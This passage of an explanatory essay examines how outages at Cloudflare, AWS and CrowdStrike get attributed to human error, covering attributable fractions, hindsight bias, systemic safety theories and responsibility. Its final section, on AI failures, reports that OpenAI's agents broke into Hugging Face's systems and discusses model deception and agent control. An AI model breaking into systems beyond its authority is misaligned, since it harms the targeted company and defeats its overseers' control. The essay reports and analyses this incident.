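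In the postmortem, Prince promised that Cloudflare would check files from its own systems as strictly as files from customers, which it had not been doing. A warning about a sudden change in the file's size could also have caught the fault. The damage spread because Cloudflare sent a new file to its whole network every few minutes to keep up with attackers' changing methods.

The fault was harder to diagnose because engineers had introduced the permissions change gradually. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions, so at first the network failed, recovered and failed again, and staff suspected an attack. Hochstein described this difficulty, in which a gradual change upstream causes an intermittent failure downstream. The file itself had no staged rollout.

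According to Amazon's postmortem, the October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, began with a fault in the automation that maintained the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. It did not begin with a new release or an operator's command. Several copies of a program updated the address list independently, so that one could continue if another failed.

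One copy had fallen unusually far behind. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it finished, another copy had applied an even newer list. The slow copy overwrote that list with its older one. The other copy then ran a clean-up that deleted old lists, including the one now in use. This left DynamoDB's main address in the Northern Virginia region empty, and the automation could not repair it.

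The missing check was either a second comparison at the moment of writing or a rule against deleting a list still in use. Operators restored the addresses by hand in about two and a half hours. The effects lasted much longer because the system that manages Amazon's rented servers also relied on DynamoDB and could not handle the backlog once the database was working again. Uptime lists the cause as a "networking system/configuration error", which could easily suggest that somebody had entered a wrong setting.

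### Why a preceding change does not prove human error

The studies give good reason to suspect a recent change when a service fails. Researchers using customer reports, internal records, news coverage and postmortems all found that changes were a common trigger, although the share ranged from about a third of outages with a known cause to about two-thirds. The studies covered different systems at different times, so the range cannot show whether the problem has improved or worsened.

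However, timing alone is weak evidence that a change caused a failure. A company that makes 144 changes a day makes one every ten minutes on average, so most of its outages will closely follow a change even if a broken cable caused them. The published percentages don't include how many changes did no harm or how often services failed when nobody was changing anything, and researchers would need both to measure the risk from changes. Engineers have stronger evidence if they can explain how the change produced the failure, or if the service recovers after they reverse the change. Cloudflare's engineers could explain the failure, and the service began to recover after they replaced the bad file with an earlier one.

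Even when a change caused the failure, the person who made it may have followed the plan and the procedure. The employees who sent CrowdStrike's update appear to have followed the company's normal process. If anyone erred in the ordinary sense, it was probably the engineers who had created the mismatch months earlier, or the managers who had exempted this kind of update from a staged rollout. At Cloudflare, the person who changed the permissions may have done what the plan required, and whoever wrote the query had relied on an assumption that was true until that day.

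At AWS, a program took the action that immediately led to the failure. Its designers had overlooked a rare sequence of events, so the failure could be called human error, but only in the broad sense that would cover almost any software bug. The term is even harder to apply when an AI agent is involved, as Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was in an interruption to AWS Cost Explorer.

People can also err without changing anything. An administrator who forgets to renew a security certificate may cause an outage when nobody has touched the system, and the uninstalled fixes in Gray's report were similar omissions. A count of faulty changes would miss these cases and include changes that people carried out correctly, so it could be too high or too low as an estimate of human error.

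The weaker claim is often enough for prevention. A company can stage its configuration changes, or make its programs keep the last working file, without deciding who was at fault. CrowdStrike responded to its outage by introducing staged rollouts for the kind of update that had failed and giving customers more control over when they received it. Those measures would also limit the damage from updates with other errors, including errors that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

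## Why do accident researchers distrust counts of human error?

CrowdStrike's outage in July 2024 had three necessary causes: a mismatch in the company's code, a validator that shared the wrong expectation, and a decision to send the update to every customer at once. An analyst tabulating outages by cause must either pick one of these or count the outage more than once. Accident researchers distrust percentages of human error partly because the figures depend so much on that choice, and partly because investigators tend to name a person as the cause.

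### How errors can cause 85% of incidents and software flaws 75%

Epidemiologists have the same problem, since most diseases have several causes. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a "sufficient cause" as a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce a disease, and calls each condition in the set a component cause. A person who breaks a hip on an icy path may have fallen because of the ice, the wrong shoes, the lack of a handrail, a strong wind and an old head injury that had damaged their balance. If each was necessary for the fall, removing any one would have prevented it.

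Suppose a company has 100 incidents in a year, and each needed a person's error, a flaw in the software, or both.

| What the incident needed | Incidents | Prevented if nobody had erred | Prevented if the software had no flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error and a flaw | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| An error but no flaw | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| A flaw but no error | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 75 |

A company that sells training could truthfully say that human error causes 85% of these incidents, and one that sells testing tools could just as truthfully say that software flaws cause 75%. Either share could be called dominant. The shares add up to 160% because the 60 joint incidents count towards both.

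If an analyst allows only one cause per incident, the percentages add up to 100, but each of those 60 incidents has to be assigned to either people or software. Assigning them all to people gives 85% human error and 15% software flaws, while assigning them all to software gives 25% human error and 75% software flaws. IBM's recent division of breaches into attacks, human error and IT failures depends on some such rule.

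Rothman and Greenland illustrate the overlap with hypothetical cancer rates. Among people who both smoke and drink, 12 in 100,000 develop head and neck cancer each year. The rate would be 3 if they did not smoke and 4 if they did not drink, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases and alcohol for 67%. Rothman and Greenland write that the sum of such shares "has no upper limit".

Shares attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%, and overlooking this leads to bad arguments. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left. The estimate may well have been too high, but this objection could not show it, because a single case can have causes at work and at home.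 *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar mistake about breast cancer, where people assumed that because the major known risk factors had a share of about 25%, the other 75% was unexplained. Likewise, if 85% is attributed to human error, better software could still prevent more than the other 15%.

Human error's share of incidents can also rise while safety improves. If the company repaired every flaw in its software, 75 incidents would disappear and the remaining 25 would all involve an error. The share would rise from 85% to 100%, even though the staff were no more careless and their errors did much less damage.

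The apparent cause also depends on which conditions vary. Rothman and Greenland describe a type of fowl whose legs turn yellow only if the birds have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will see yellow legs in only one, and conclude that the color is genetic. If another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, he will conclude that the color comes from the diet. A company whose teams all use the same release tool is like the first farmer. The tool may contribute to every incident, but since only the teams differ, carelessness on some teams will look like the cause.

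The 85% is still the share of incidents that the company would avoid if nobody ever made an error. No company can achieve that, so managers need to know how much of each cause they can remove and at what cost. If training prevented a tenth of the errors, and those errors were typical, it would prevent 8 or 9 incidents. A testing tool that caught half the flaws would prevent about 37, even though flaws have the smaller share.

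### Why harmless errors matter

The 85% is the probability that an incident involved an error. It is easy to mistake it for the probability that an error leads to an incident, which could be far lower. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(incident given error) = P(error given incident) × P(incident) ÷ P(error)

Incident records give only P(error given incident). Finding P(error) also requires counting the errors that did no harm. Half of the errors by the company's staff led to an incident if they made 170 during the year, but only one in a thousand did if they made 85,000.

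To measure how much errors raise the risk of an incident, investigators must also look at tasks done without errors. Suppose staff carried out a million tasks and made an error in 10,000 of them. If 85 incidents came from the tasks with errors and 15 from the other 990,000, an error multiplied the risk by roughly 560, even though more than 99% of errors led to no incident.

A high share can also be meaningless. Suppose investigators find a departure from procedure in 85 of the 100 incidents, without showing that it was necessary for the incident to occur, and staff also depart from procedure in 85% of their ordinary tasks. The risk of an incident is then one in 10,000 whether or not they follow the procedure. Uptime's respondents named failure to follow procedures as the most common form of human error, but they were describing outages. Finding out whether staff followed procedures more closely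 when nothing went wrong would require observing ordinary work at the same data centres.

Such data are scarce because organisations seldom investigate days without incident. *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* notes that people can detect and correct an error before it contributes to a failure, and many of those errors presumably leave no record. In *The concept of human error*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen wrote that researchers had put considerable resources into classifying fragments of behaviour as errors, without significant success, and that databases of human error still did not exist.

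The missing data would make software look less dangerous too. Richard Cook, a University of Chicago physician who studied accidents in medicine and other fields, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that such systems are too complex to run without several flaws, and that people treat each flaw as minor because it cannot cause a failure alone. He also pointed out that the people who operate a system stop most of the failures that get past its technical defences. Incident counts include their errors but leave out these rescues. If the company in the example replaced its staff with a machine that never made their errors, it would avoid 85 incidents, but it might have new ones that the staff used to prevent. Nobody could estimate the net effect from incident records.

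### Where the search for causes ends

Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. Rasmussen concluded in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that the causes people identify after an accident depend on a pragmatic "stop rule". In his work on accidents, he wrote that the search tends to end when the information runs out, or when the investigator reaches a familiar kind of event that seems to be enough of an explanation or finds something with a known remedy.

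A person's error often satisfies all of these conditions. An investigator can seldom trace what went on in somebody's head, everyone is familiar with forgetfulness, and the organisation already knows how to retrain or discipline an employee. Rasmussen wrote that inquiries typically identified the root cause as an error by somebody directly involved in the events, such as a pilot or a train driver.

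Someone investigating the leak of Claude Code's source could stop at the person who packaged the release, as Anthropic's spokesperson did, or at the manual step, as Cherny did. Another investigator might ask why the step was still manual a year after a similar exposure, and stop at the team's priorities or the pressure to release quickly. All of these explanations could be true, and each would go under a different heading in a table of causes.

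The order of events also makes people more likely to name a person as the cause. Rothman and Greenland observe that people think of the switch as the cause of a light going on, although the light also needs power, wiring and a working bulb. People single out the switch because it usually acts last and the light comes on at once. In many outages, an operator's command likewise comes last, while another cause might be a design decision made years before.

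Investigators may also stop early for social reasons. *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a post on Kitchen Soap, a blog about running large websites, suggests that engineers who are uncomfortable discussing mistakes want to finish the investigation quickly, which encourages them to oversimplify the causes and remedies.

### Hindsight

An investigator who knows how events turned out may overestimate how clearly the people involved could have foreseen the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of its likelihood.

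Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, along with four possible outcomes. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkas of Nepal. The possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. A "before" group did not learn how the war ended. Four "after" groups read the same passage with an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as true for each group, so three of the groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the information in the passage.

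Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment with four different events, for a total of 24 comparisons. In every one, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than students who had not. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. In one version, students who were not told the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. On average, reading that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled its perceived odds. At that rate, a danger that looked like a 10% risk beforehand would look like about 18% afterwards.

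The outcome that students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read of a British victory rated the relevance of this fact 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who read of a Gurka victory rated it 4.1. Something similar could happen to an engineer reading Cloudflare's logs from November 2025. The change to database permissions stands out to anyone who knows that it caused the outage, but the staff on duty suspected an attack.

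People find it hard to correct for this effect because they seldom notice it. In later experiments, Fischhoff found that students who knew the outcome overestimated how much they would have known without it, and how much other students had known without it.

Later studies have not always found the same effect. FORRT's replication catalogue page, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Two failed, and the successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, tested 890 people. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports average estimates of about 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight, close to Fischhoff's original difference. But participants in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew the outcome,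 although they still misremembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been.

Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight bias do not support Cook's claim that it is "the primary obstacle to accident investigation". The participants were students who spent less than half an hour on short texts, whereas an investigator may have weeks and a full set of logs. Fischhoff also acknowledged that people can legitimately learn from outcomes, since a failure can reveal that a danger was greater than anyone had reason to think. Still, the experiments give investigators good reason to write down what each person knew at each moment before judging what that person did.

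### Why people single out whoever broke a rule

People also tend to treat whatever was abnormal as the cause. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe discuss a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Both acts were necessary for the problem. When people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each person had caused it, the average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

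This might only show that people wanted to blame the professor. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) tested stories in which a norm was broken but nobody deserved blame, with 3,422 participants. In one story, a patient could receive a drug only if both a pharmacist and a doctor signed for it. The doctor signed against hospital policy, and the patient recovered. Participants still rated the doctor's decision as more of a cause of the recovery than the pharmacist's, by 3.9 to 2.5. In another story, a machine short-circuited because a black wire and a red wire touched the battery at the same time, though only the black wire was supposed to touch it. Participants rated the red wire 4.9 as a cause and the black wire 2.7. The 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy showed the same pattern.

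Hitchcock and Knobe defend this habit. Any incident has countless necessary conditions, most of them not worth changing, and people need some way to choose what to fix. Restoring what is normal is often sensible, because the rest of the system was built around it. If the worker responsible for oiling a machine forgets, the manager could prevent the next breakdown by giving the job to another worker, but that might disrupt the other worker's duties. It is usually better to make sure that the person responsible does the job.

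Hitchcock and Knobe's argument is a good reason to look at the rule-breaker, but it works best where the rules were sound. An organisation writes its own procedures, and if they don't require a safeguard, leaving it out breaks no rule. CrowdStrike routinely sent detection data to all customers at once, so the lack of a staged rollout was normal there until the outage. If one employee had also skipped a step that week, many people would have named that employee as the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe say only that the habit of singling out rule-breaking generally directs people towards good remedies, not always towards the best one.

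### The 94% of car crashes

The best-known statistic of this kind outside computing comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its researchers investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene between 2005 and 2007 and weighted them to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) reports that they assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%. The reason was unknown in the remaining 2%.

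The critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that made the crash happen, and NHTSA describes it as often the last failure in the chain. Researchers normally assigned only one per crash. NHTSA warns in its report that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", nor as assigning fault to the driver, the vehicle or the environment. It repeats the warning in the section on each.

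These rules heavily favour assigning the critical reason to the driver. If a driver fails to see a pedestrian on a badly lit road, the last failure is the driver's, and the lighting can appear only in the survey's separate list of associated factors. Road design was the critical reason in an estimated 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes. A road's layout is rarely the last thing to go wrong, because it has been there for years. The 2% figure for vehicles is also weak evidence that the vehicles were sound, because researchers did not inspect them in detail and mostly recorded faults visible from the outside, such as worn tires.

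The driver category is also broad. It includes inattention and other failures to notice something (41% of driver-related cases), poor decisions such as driving too fast for the conditions (33%), and falling asleep. Remedies for misjudging a gap have little in common with remedies for driving tired after a night shift.

Many people have ignored the warning. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Solution* (2020) criticised several organisations and the US Transportation Secretary for citing human error as the cause of crashes. In testimony to Maine's legislature, a supporter of a bill argued against vehicle inspections. He attached the NHTSA report and wrote that drivers cause 94% of accidents, "while only 2% are caused by mechanical failure". He may have been right about inspections, but the NHTSA survey could not show it because it did not inspect vehicles in detail.

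An older American study, published in 1979, found that driver error contributed to 92.6% of accidents. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, identifies this study and the one behind the newer figure as the likely sources of most such claims. The two figures do not confirm each other, because contributing to a crash is a different measure from being its last failure. The percentages for data breaches also counted different things.

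### Four accounts that start from the system

Some researchers conclude that analysts should count human errors more carefully. Charles Perrow, Richard Cook, Sidney Dekker and Nancy Leveson went further and argued that investigators should explain accidents mainly through the organisation and design of the system. They agree that looking for the person who erred is a poor way to prevent accidents, but they differ on why and on what would work.

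Perrow, an American sociologist, developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it in *Normal Accidents* in 1984. In some technologies, parts can affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor see, which he called interactive complexity. Some also have so little slack that a failure spreads before anybody can step in, which he called tight coupling. A system with both properties will sometimes have a serious accident even if everyone does their job well, and in that sense the accident is "normal". Perrow thought that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity, and that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

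Amazon's outage in October 2025 fits his theory well. Several programs interacted in a rare sequence that their designers had overlooked, and other services failed because they depended on the same database. The theory is harder to use before a failure, because analysts have no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, and they may be tempted to rate a system as more complex once it has failed.

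Cook shared Perrow's view that failures combine unexpectedly, but he was more interested in the people who keep complex systems working. In a treatise of 18 short claims, he wrote that attributing an accident to a root cause is "fundamentally wrong" because no contributor is sufficient alone, and that people do it out of a social need to blame something specific. Practitioners have to keep producing while also preventing accidents, and outsiders notice the second duty only after a failure. Every action practitioners take is a gamble, including the ones that turn out well. Engineers who run websites adopted these ideas early, and Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009) recommended Cook's treatise as required reading for the industry.

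Cook also doubted the usual repairs, arguing that an identical accident is already very unlikely because the mixture of hidden flaws keeps changing, and that new safeguards add complexity of their own. He presented no data for these general claims. But Claude Code's source was exposed twice in about a year, and Cloudflare had two storage outages in early 2025, which suggests that similar failures recur when the conditions behind them remain.

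Dekker, a safety researcher, focuses on what the situation looked like to the person in it. He calls this the "new view" of human error and traces it to Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, whose 1947 study of military pilots linked many of their errors to the design of cockpit controls. On this view, the investigator has to explain an error by showing why the action made sense at the time. The Cloudflare employee who disabled a whole storage gateway, for example, was trying to deal with a phishing complaint. An investigator following Dekker would ask what the screen showed, what the employee expected the control to do, and how often the same routine had worked before.

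Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Her model, STAMP, represents an organisation as a hierarchy in which each level sets limits on the one below and receives information back from it. Regulators constrain companies, managers constrain engineers, and operators or software control the physical process. An accident occurs when these controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because a person or program is using an incorrect model of the process. For example, CrowdStrike's validator worked exactly as written, but its model of what the software supplied was wrong.

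Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* criticises engineers for confusing safety with reliability, since a system can be unsafe even when every part works as designed. It also objects to models that represent accidents as chains of events, because the choice of events is subjective. Leveson built on the work of Rasmussen, whom *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* credits with the first engineering model to combine social and technical causes, and with a theory of how accidents develop gradually. Under competitive pressure, an organisation moves towards high risk through many small savings that each look reasonable, and an investigator who looks only at the final day will miss that movement.

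The four researchers disagree most about what engineers can achieve. Perrow expected some systems to remain dangerous however well people designed them. Leveson believes that engineers can identify the necessary limits and build controls to enforce them. Cook relied more on experienced practitioners who adapt as conditions change, and he warned that new controls can hinder them. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) argues against Erik Hollnagel's "Safety-II", a position close to Cook's. She writes that the engineering practice Hollnagel criticises has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers actually do.

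It is easier to show that counts of human error are misleading than to show that any of these alternatives prevents more accidents. Investigators who look for organisational causes will usually find some, as will those who look for operator error. Stop rules apply to systemic investigations too. An investigator stops at a missing control or a production target because they consider it a good place to intervene, but somebody else could always ask why the target existed.

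### Does anybody remain responsible?

Critics of the systemic accounts worry that these accounts can leave nobody responsible. If time pressure explains the engineer's action, then competition explains the manager's, and investors' expectations explain the competition, so everyone was responding to conditions that somebody else had created. A company might welcome this conclusion, since blaming "the system" can be as convenient as blaming an employee if nobody then has to answer for the failure. Some violations are also plainly culpable, as when people ignore rules they understand, for their own convenience and at other people's risk.

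Three engineers could each release software without running a required check, for different reasons. The first forgets. The second skips it because it takes an hour and everybody on the team skips it, as the managers know. The third works on a team that always runs the check, but turns it off to leave early and hides this. A systemic investigator could recommend the same fix in all three cases, preventing anyone from releasing software without the check. That may well be the best fix, but the working conditions do not explain the third engineer's action, because colleagues in the same conditions ran the check.

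Reason and others have recommended a "substitution test" for such cases. The investigator asks whether a similarly qualified person, in the same position and with the same information, might well have done the same thing. If so, punishing the individual makes little sense. The first two engineers would usually pass the test, and the third would fail. The second team's managers would still bear some responsibility.

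Cook would object that investigators call actions errors or violations only after an accident, when hindsight influences them. This is a serious problem for judgement calls, such as whether an alert deserved attention, but less serious for deliberate violations. An investigator can check whether the rule existed, whether the person knew it and whether others followed it without considering the outcome. Luck still affects who gets investigated. If ten engineers secretly skip the check and only one release fails, an organisation that punishes only the engineer responsible for that release is punishing bad luck as much as the decision to skip the check.

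Dekker objects that threatening operators with punishment is "invariably counterproductive", because they learn to hide how they really work and, as Reason also warned, stop reporting problems. The organisation then loses the information it needs about harmless errors. His argument is plausible for slips and lapses, which people cannot choose to avoid, but less convincing for violations. In *The Human Contribution*, Reason compares routine violations to the muddy tracks that walkers make across a park when the official paths are too long. He attributes these violations to awkward procedures and to environments that rarely punish violations or reward compliance. If indifference encourages violations, some enforcement should discourage them, so "invariably" is too strong.

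An organisation can protect people who report their mistakes without excusing all misconduct. In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to the Aviation Safety Reporting System can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover deliberate violations or crimes. A similar rule for engineers would encourage them to report that they forgot a step, without protecting anyone who hid a shortcut.

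Including a manager's failure in the explanation of an incident does not excuse the employee. A manager who knew that a team was skipping a check can be fully responsible for tolerating it, and an engineer who concealed a failed test is still fully responsible for concealing it. The fear that individuals will escape responsibility assumes that there is a fixed amount of it to divide, which is the same mistake as in the argument about occupational cancer.

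Cook's treatise gives an investigator little help in deciding where to stop tracing causes, since it treats the attribution of causes mainly as a social need. Leveson's model is more useful because it specifies which level was supposed to enforce which limit, so an investigator can ask who held that duty and whether they had the means to perform it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Hitchcock and Knobe cite, proposed treating as the cause whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. In most software incidents that would be the company, since adding an automatic check would cost less than eliminating its employees' mistakes.

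People who could easily have prevented an incident are not necessarily to blame for it. CrowdStrike's managers could have released their data updates in stages, but they had a reason to put speed first. Whether they deserve blame depends on what they knew about the danger before July 2024, whether anyone had warned them, and how seriously they had weighed that danger against the benefit to customers.

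## How far do faulty AI models trace back to their developers' mistakes?

An AI model's behaviour is harder to trace than a software fault like CrowdStrike's, because developers train the model on examples and feedback instead of writing code that specifies what it will do. Several researchers still argue that AI failures are often ordinary engineering and management failures of a kind that other industries have learned to prevent.

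### The argument from ordinary engineering failure

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that many AI products do harm simply because they don't work. They started with a public list of more than 800 incidents and controversies, and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a product described as AI or data-driven had failed and reportedly caused harm. Some products were meant to do the impossible, such as infer criminality from a person's face. Others had design flaws or lacked safety features, failed in conditions their developers had not tested, or never had the abilities the seller claimed.

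Idaho's formula for setting disability assistance is an example of a failure that can be explained without a theory of machine intelligence. In 2011, the state tried to calculate how much Medicaid support each person should receive. Its developers had to throw out two-thirds of the historical records because of data-entry errors and entries that made no sense, then built the formula from the rest. Some people's support fell drastically. The staff who reviewed appeals could have caught the errors, but they felt they didn't have the authority or expertise to question the result.

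Raji and colleagues show how varied such failures are, but not how common, because they selected cases of failure and did not count how many fell into each category. Their list also includes failures that engineers cannot fully prevent. For example, researchers tried to make image-recognition models more robust by testing them on artificially altered pictures, but the models still failed when the lighting or pose changed in real pictures.

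In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, applies Leveson's view of safety to AI, in which safety depends on the whole system, including its users and the organisations around it. One of his examples is a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla's Autopilot did not brake for a truck crossing the road. Tesla's first statement said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the truck's white side against a bright sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) acknowledged errors by both drivers, but it also found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a crossing truck, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

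Dobbe expects models to fail, so he asks whether something else will prevent harm when they do. On this view, Tesla's developers made a bigger mistake by letting drivers rely on the cameras where the cameras were known to be inadequate than by failing to make them detect a truck. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies the same approach to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the risks from advanced AI.

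The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They hold developers and deployers primarily responsible for preventing accidents, and expect market forces to provide enough incentive in many cases, with regulation filling the gaps. Their main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly had the most cautious safety culture and became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety contributed to these outcomes, but they discuss only four companies, including Tesla, which is a small sample.

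In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat misalignment separately from accidents, because a misaligned system may work exactly as designed even though its design did not capture what people wanted. But they doubt that such a system could cause a catastrophe. A company would first try it on less important tasks, where a system that took instructions too literally would fail and have to be redesigned. They call deception by a model "a mere engineering problem", which developers should address through testing and monitoring.

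That prediction assumes that companies will be cautious. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues that the most aggressive companies will set the pace of adoption, not the hospitals and courts that Narayanan and Kapoor studied. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it a normal technology. Also, even if deception is an engineering problem, engineers may not have a solution.

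Narayanan and Kapoor published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026) after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They write that known methods of control would have prevented the incident, and that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they also say that controlling agents "is not a solved problem", and that it will remain possible as agents improve only with enough investment. They therefore see both a lapse in process and a gap in knowledge. In 2022, Raji and colleagues had dismissed fears of losing control as extremely premature, arguing that a system must work before it can work too well. Their objection is weaker now that agents can break into another company's systems.

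### What incident collections record

The AI Incident Database is an obvious place to check how often developers' mistakes cause failures, but it collects reports from the popular, trade and academic press rather than the findings of expert investigators. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, modelled it partly on aviation accident records, which do contain such findings, so that companies would stop repeating each other's mistakes. Each incident can have many reports. The entry for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes had 18, whose authors disagreed about how far technology or people were responsible. McGregor deliberately left such disputes unresolved and let other groups add their own classifications.

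Coverage depends on what journalists find interesting. McGregor notes that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging, more sensational or both. A chatbot that insults a celebrity is likely to make the news, while a model that wrongly rejects a few loan applications each week may not. Developers also seldom have a reason to publicise failures they catch before release.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, examined the causes of the database's 92 incidents and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. In three of these, people manipulated an AI system into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. Two were hacks, and one was a fake video and audio recording of a public official. In the other two, a video-game opponent exploited a bug to overpower players, and Wikipedia bots repeatedly reversed each other's edits. Williams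 and Yampolskiy conclude that, if the collection is representative, most AI incidents are accidental. But "accidental" would cover both a developer's careless mistake and behaviour that no developer could have foreseen.

Press reports of AI incidents rarely give the technical cause. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, developed a way to infer it. An annotator starts with the system's purpose, which the reports nearly always give, and finds earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose. The annotator then uses those incidents and expert knowledge to infer which methods the developers probably used and what probably went wrong. In one of their examples, a social network translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them", which led to his arrest. The system's purpose was clear, but outsiders had to infer the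 model and its fault from what they knew about other translation systems.

Annotators marked a label "known" if they were nearly certain of it and "potential" otherwise. Across the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". That figure includes labels for purposes, which are the easiest to establish, so the share was probably higher for causes. A wrong guess about one incident can also lead to further errors, because it becomes evidence about the next similar one.

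These labels also don't measure how often management was at fault, because Pittaras and McGregor recorded only technical causes, such as biased data, and planned to add other perspectives later. They assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each incident, so shares by cause would overlap, as the shares for human error and software flaws do.

For the first edition of the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published in 2024, Slattery and colleagues collected 777 risks from 43 published frameworks and coded whether a person or an AI system caused each one. They attributed 51% to AI systems and 34% to people. Later editions have roughly doubled the list, so these shares may have changed. In any edition, the shares compare human and AI causes only indirectly, because they cover risks experts have written about, including harms that have never happened,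 and depend on how each risk is worded. "The model gives biased advice" names an AI system as the cause, while "developers train the model on biased data" names people, although both could describe the same failure.

For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build software around existing AI models, surveyed another 86 practitioners, and compared developers' concerns with 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Developers were generally well aware of what could go wrong, but often did too little about it when preparing a project and choosing a model. They lacked concrete guidelines, and the models often came with poor documentation. This supports the argument from ordinary failure, since better documentation and checklists are familiar remedies. But the researchers did not establish how the developers behind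 the 874 incidents had worked, so the study cannot show how many incidents those remedies would have prevented.

All these collections also omit how many systems are in use and how much people use them. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, explain that companies often keep reliability data to themselves. Self-driving cars are a partial exception, because California publishes how often test vehicles hand control back to the driver, and researchers can adjust for the distance driven. Without similar figures for chatbots and agents, a rise in incidents could mean that developers have become more careless, more people use AI, or more journalists write about it.

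### Would a known procedure have prevented it?

Developers' accounts of particular failures contain details that the databases lack, which can help us assess whether a known procedure would have prevented each failure. The procedure must predate the failure, because anyone who knows the outcome can think of a test that would have caught it. It must also leave the developer with a useful product, since releasing nothing would prevent every failure.

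*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes a failure that meets both conditions. The researchers were training a language model to continue passages of text in ways that people preferred. People compared samples of its writing, a second model learned to predict their judgements as a numerical reward, and the training adjusted the language model to earn a higher reward. Then a code change reversed the reward's sign, so the training favoured whatever people liked least. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

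An automatic test could have caught the bug by checking that a good sample earned a higher reward than a bad one. Ziegler and colleagues also suggested letting anyone rating the text halt the training, much as any worker in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line. The mistake fully explains the behaviour, since a model trained with the correct sign did not behave this way. But the case also shows that training can magnify a small mistake. The reversed sign, which in an accounting program would have produced wrong numbers, produced a model that wrote fluently and did the opposite of what its developers wanted.

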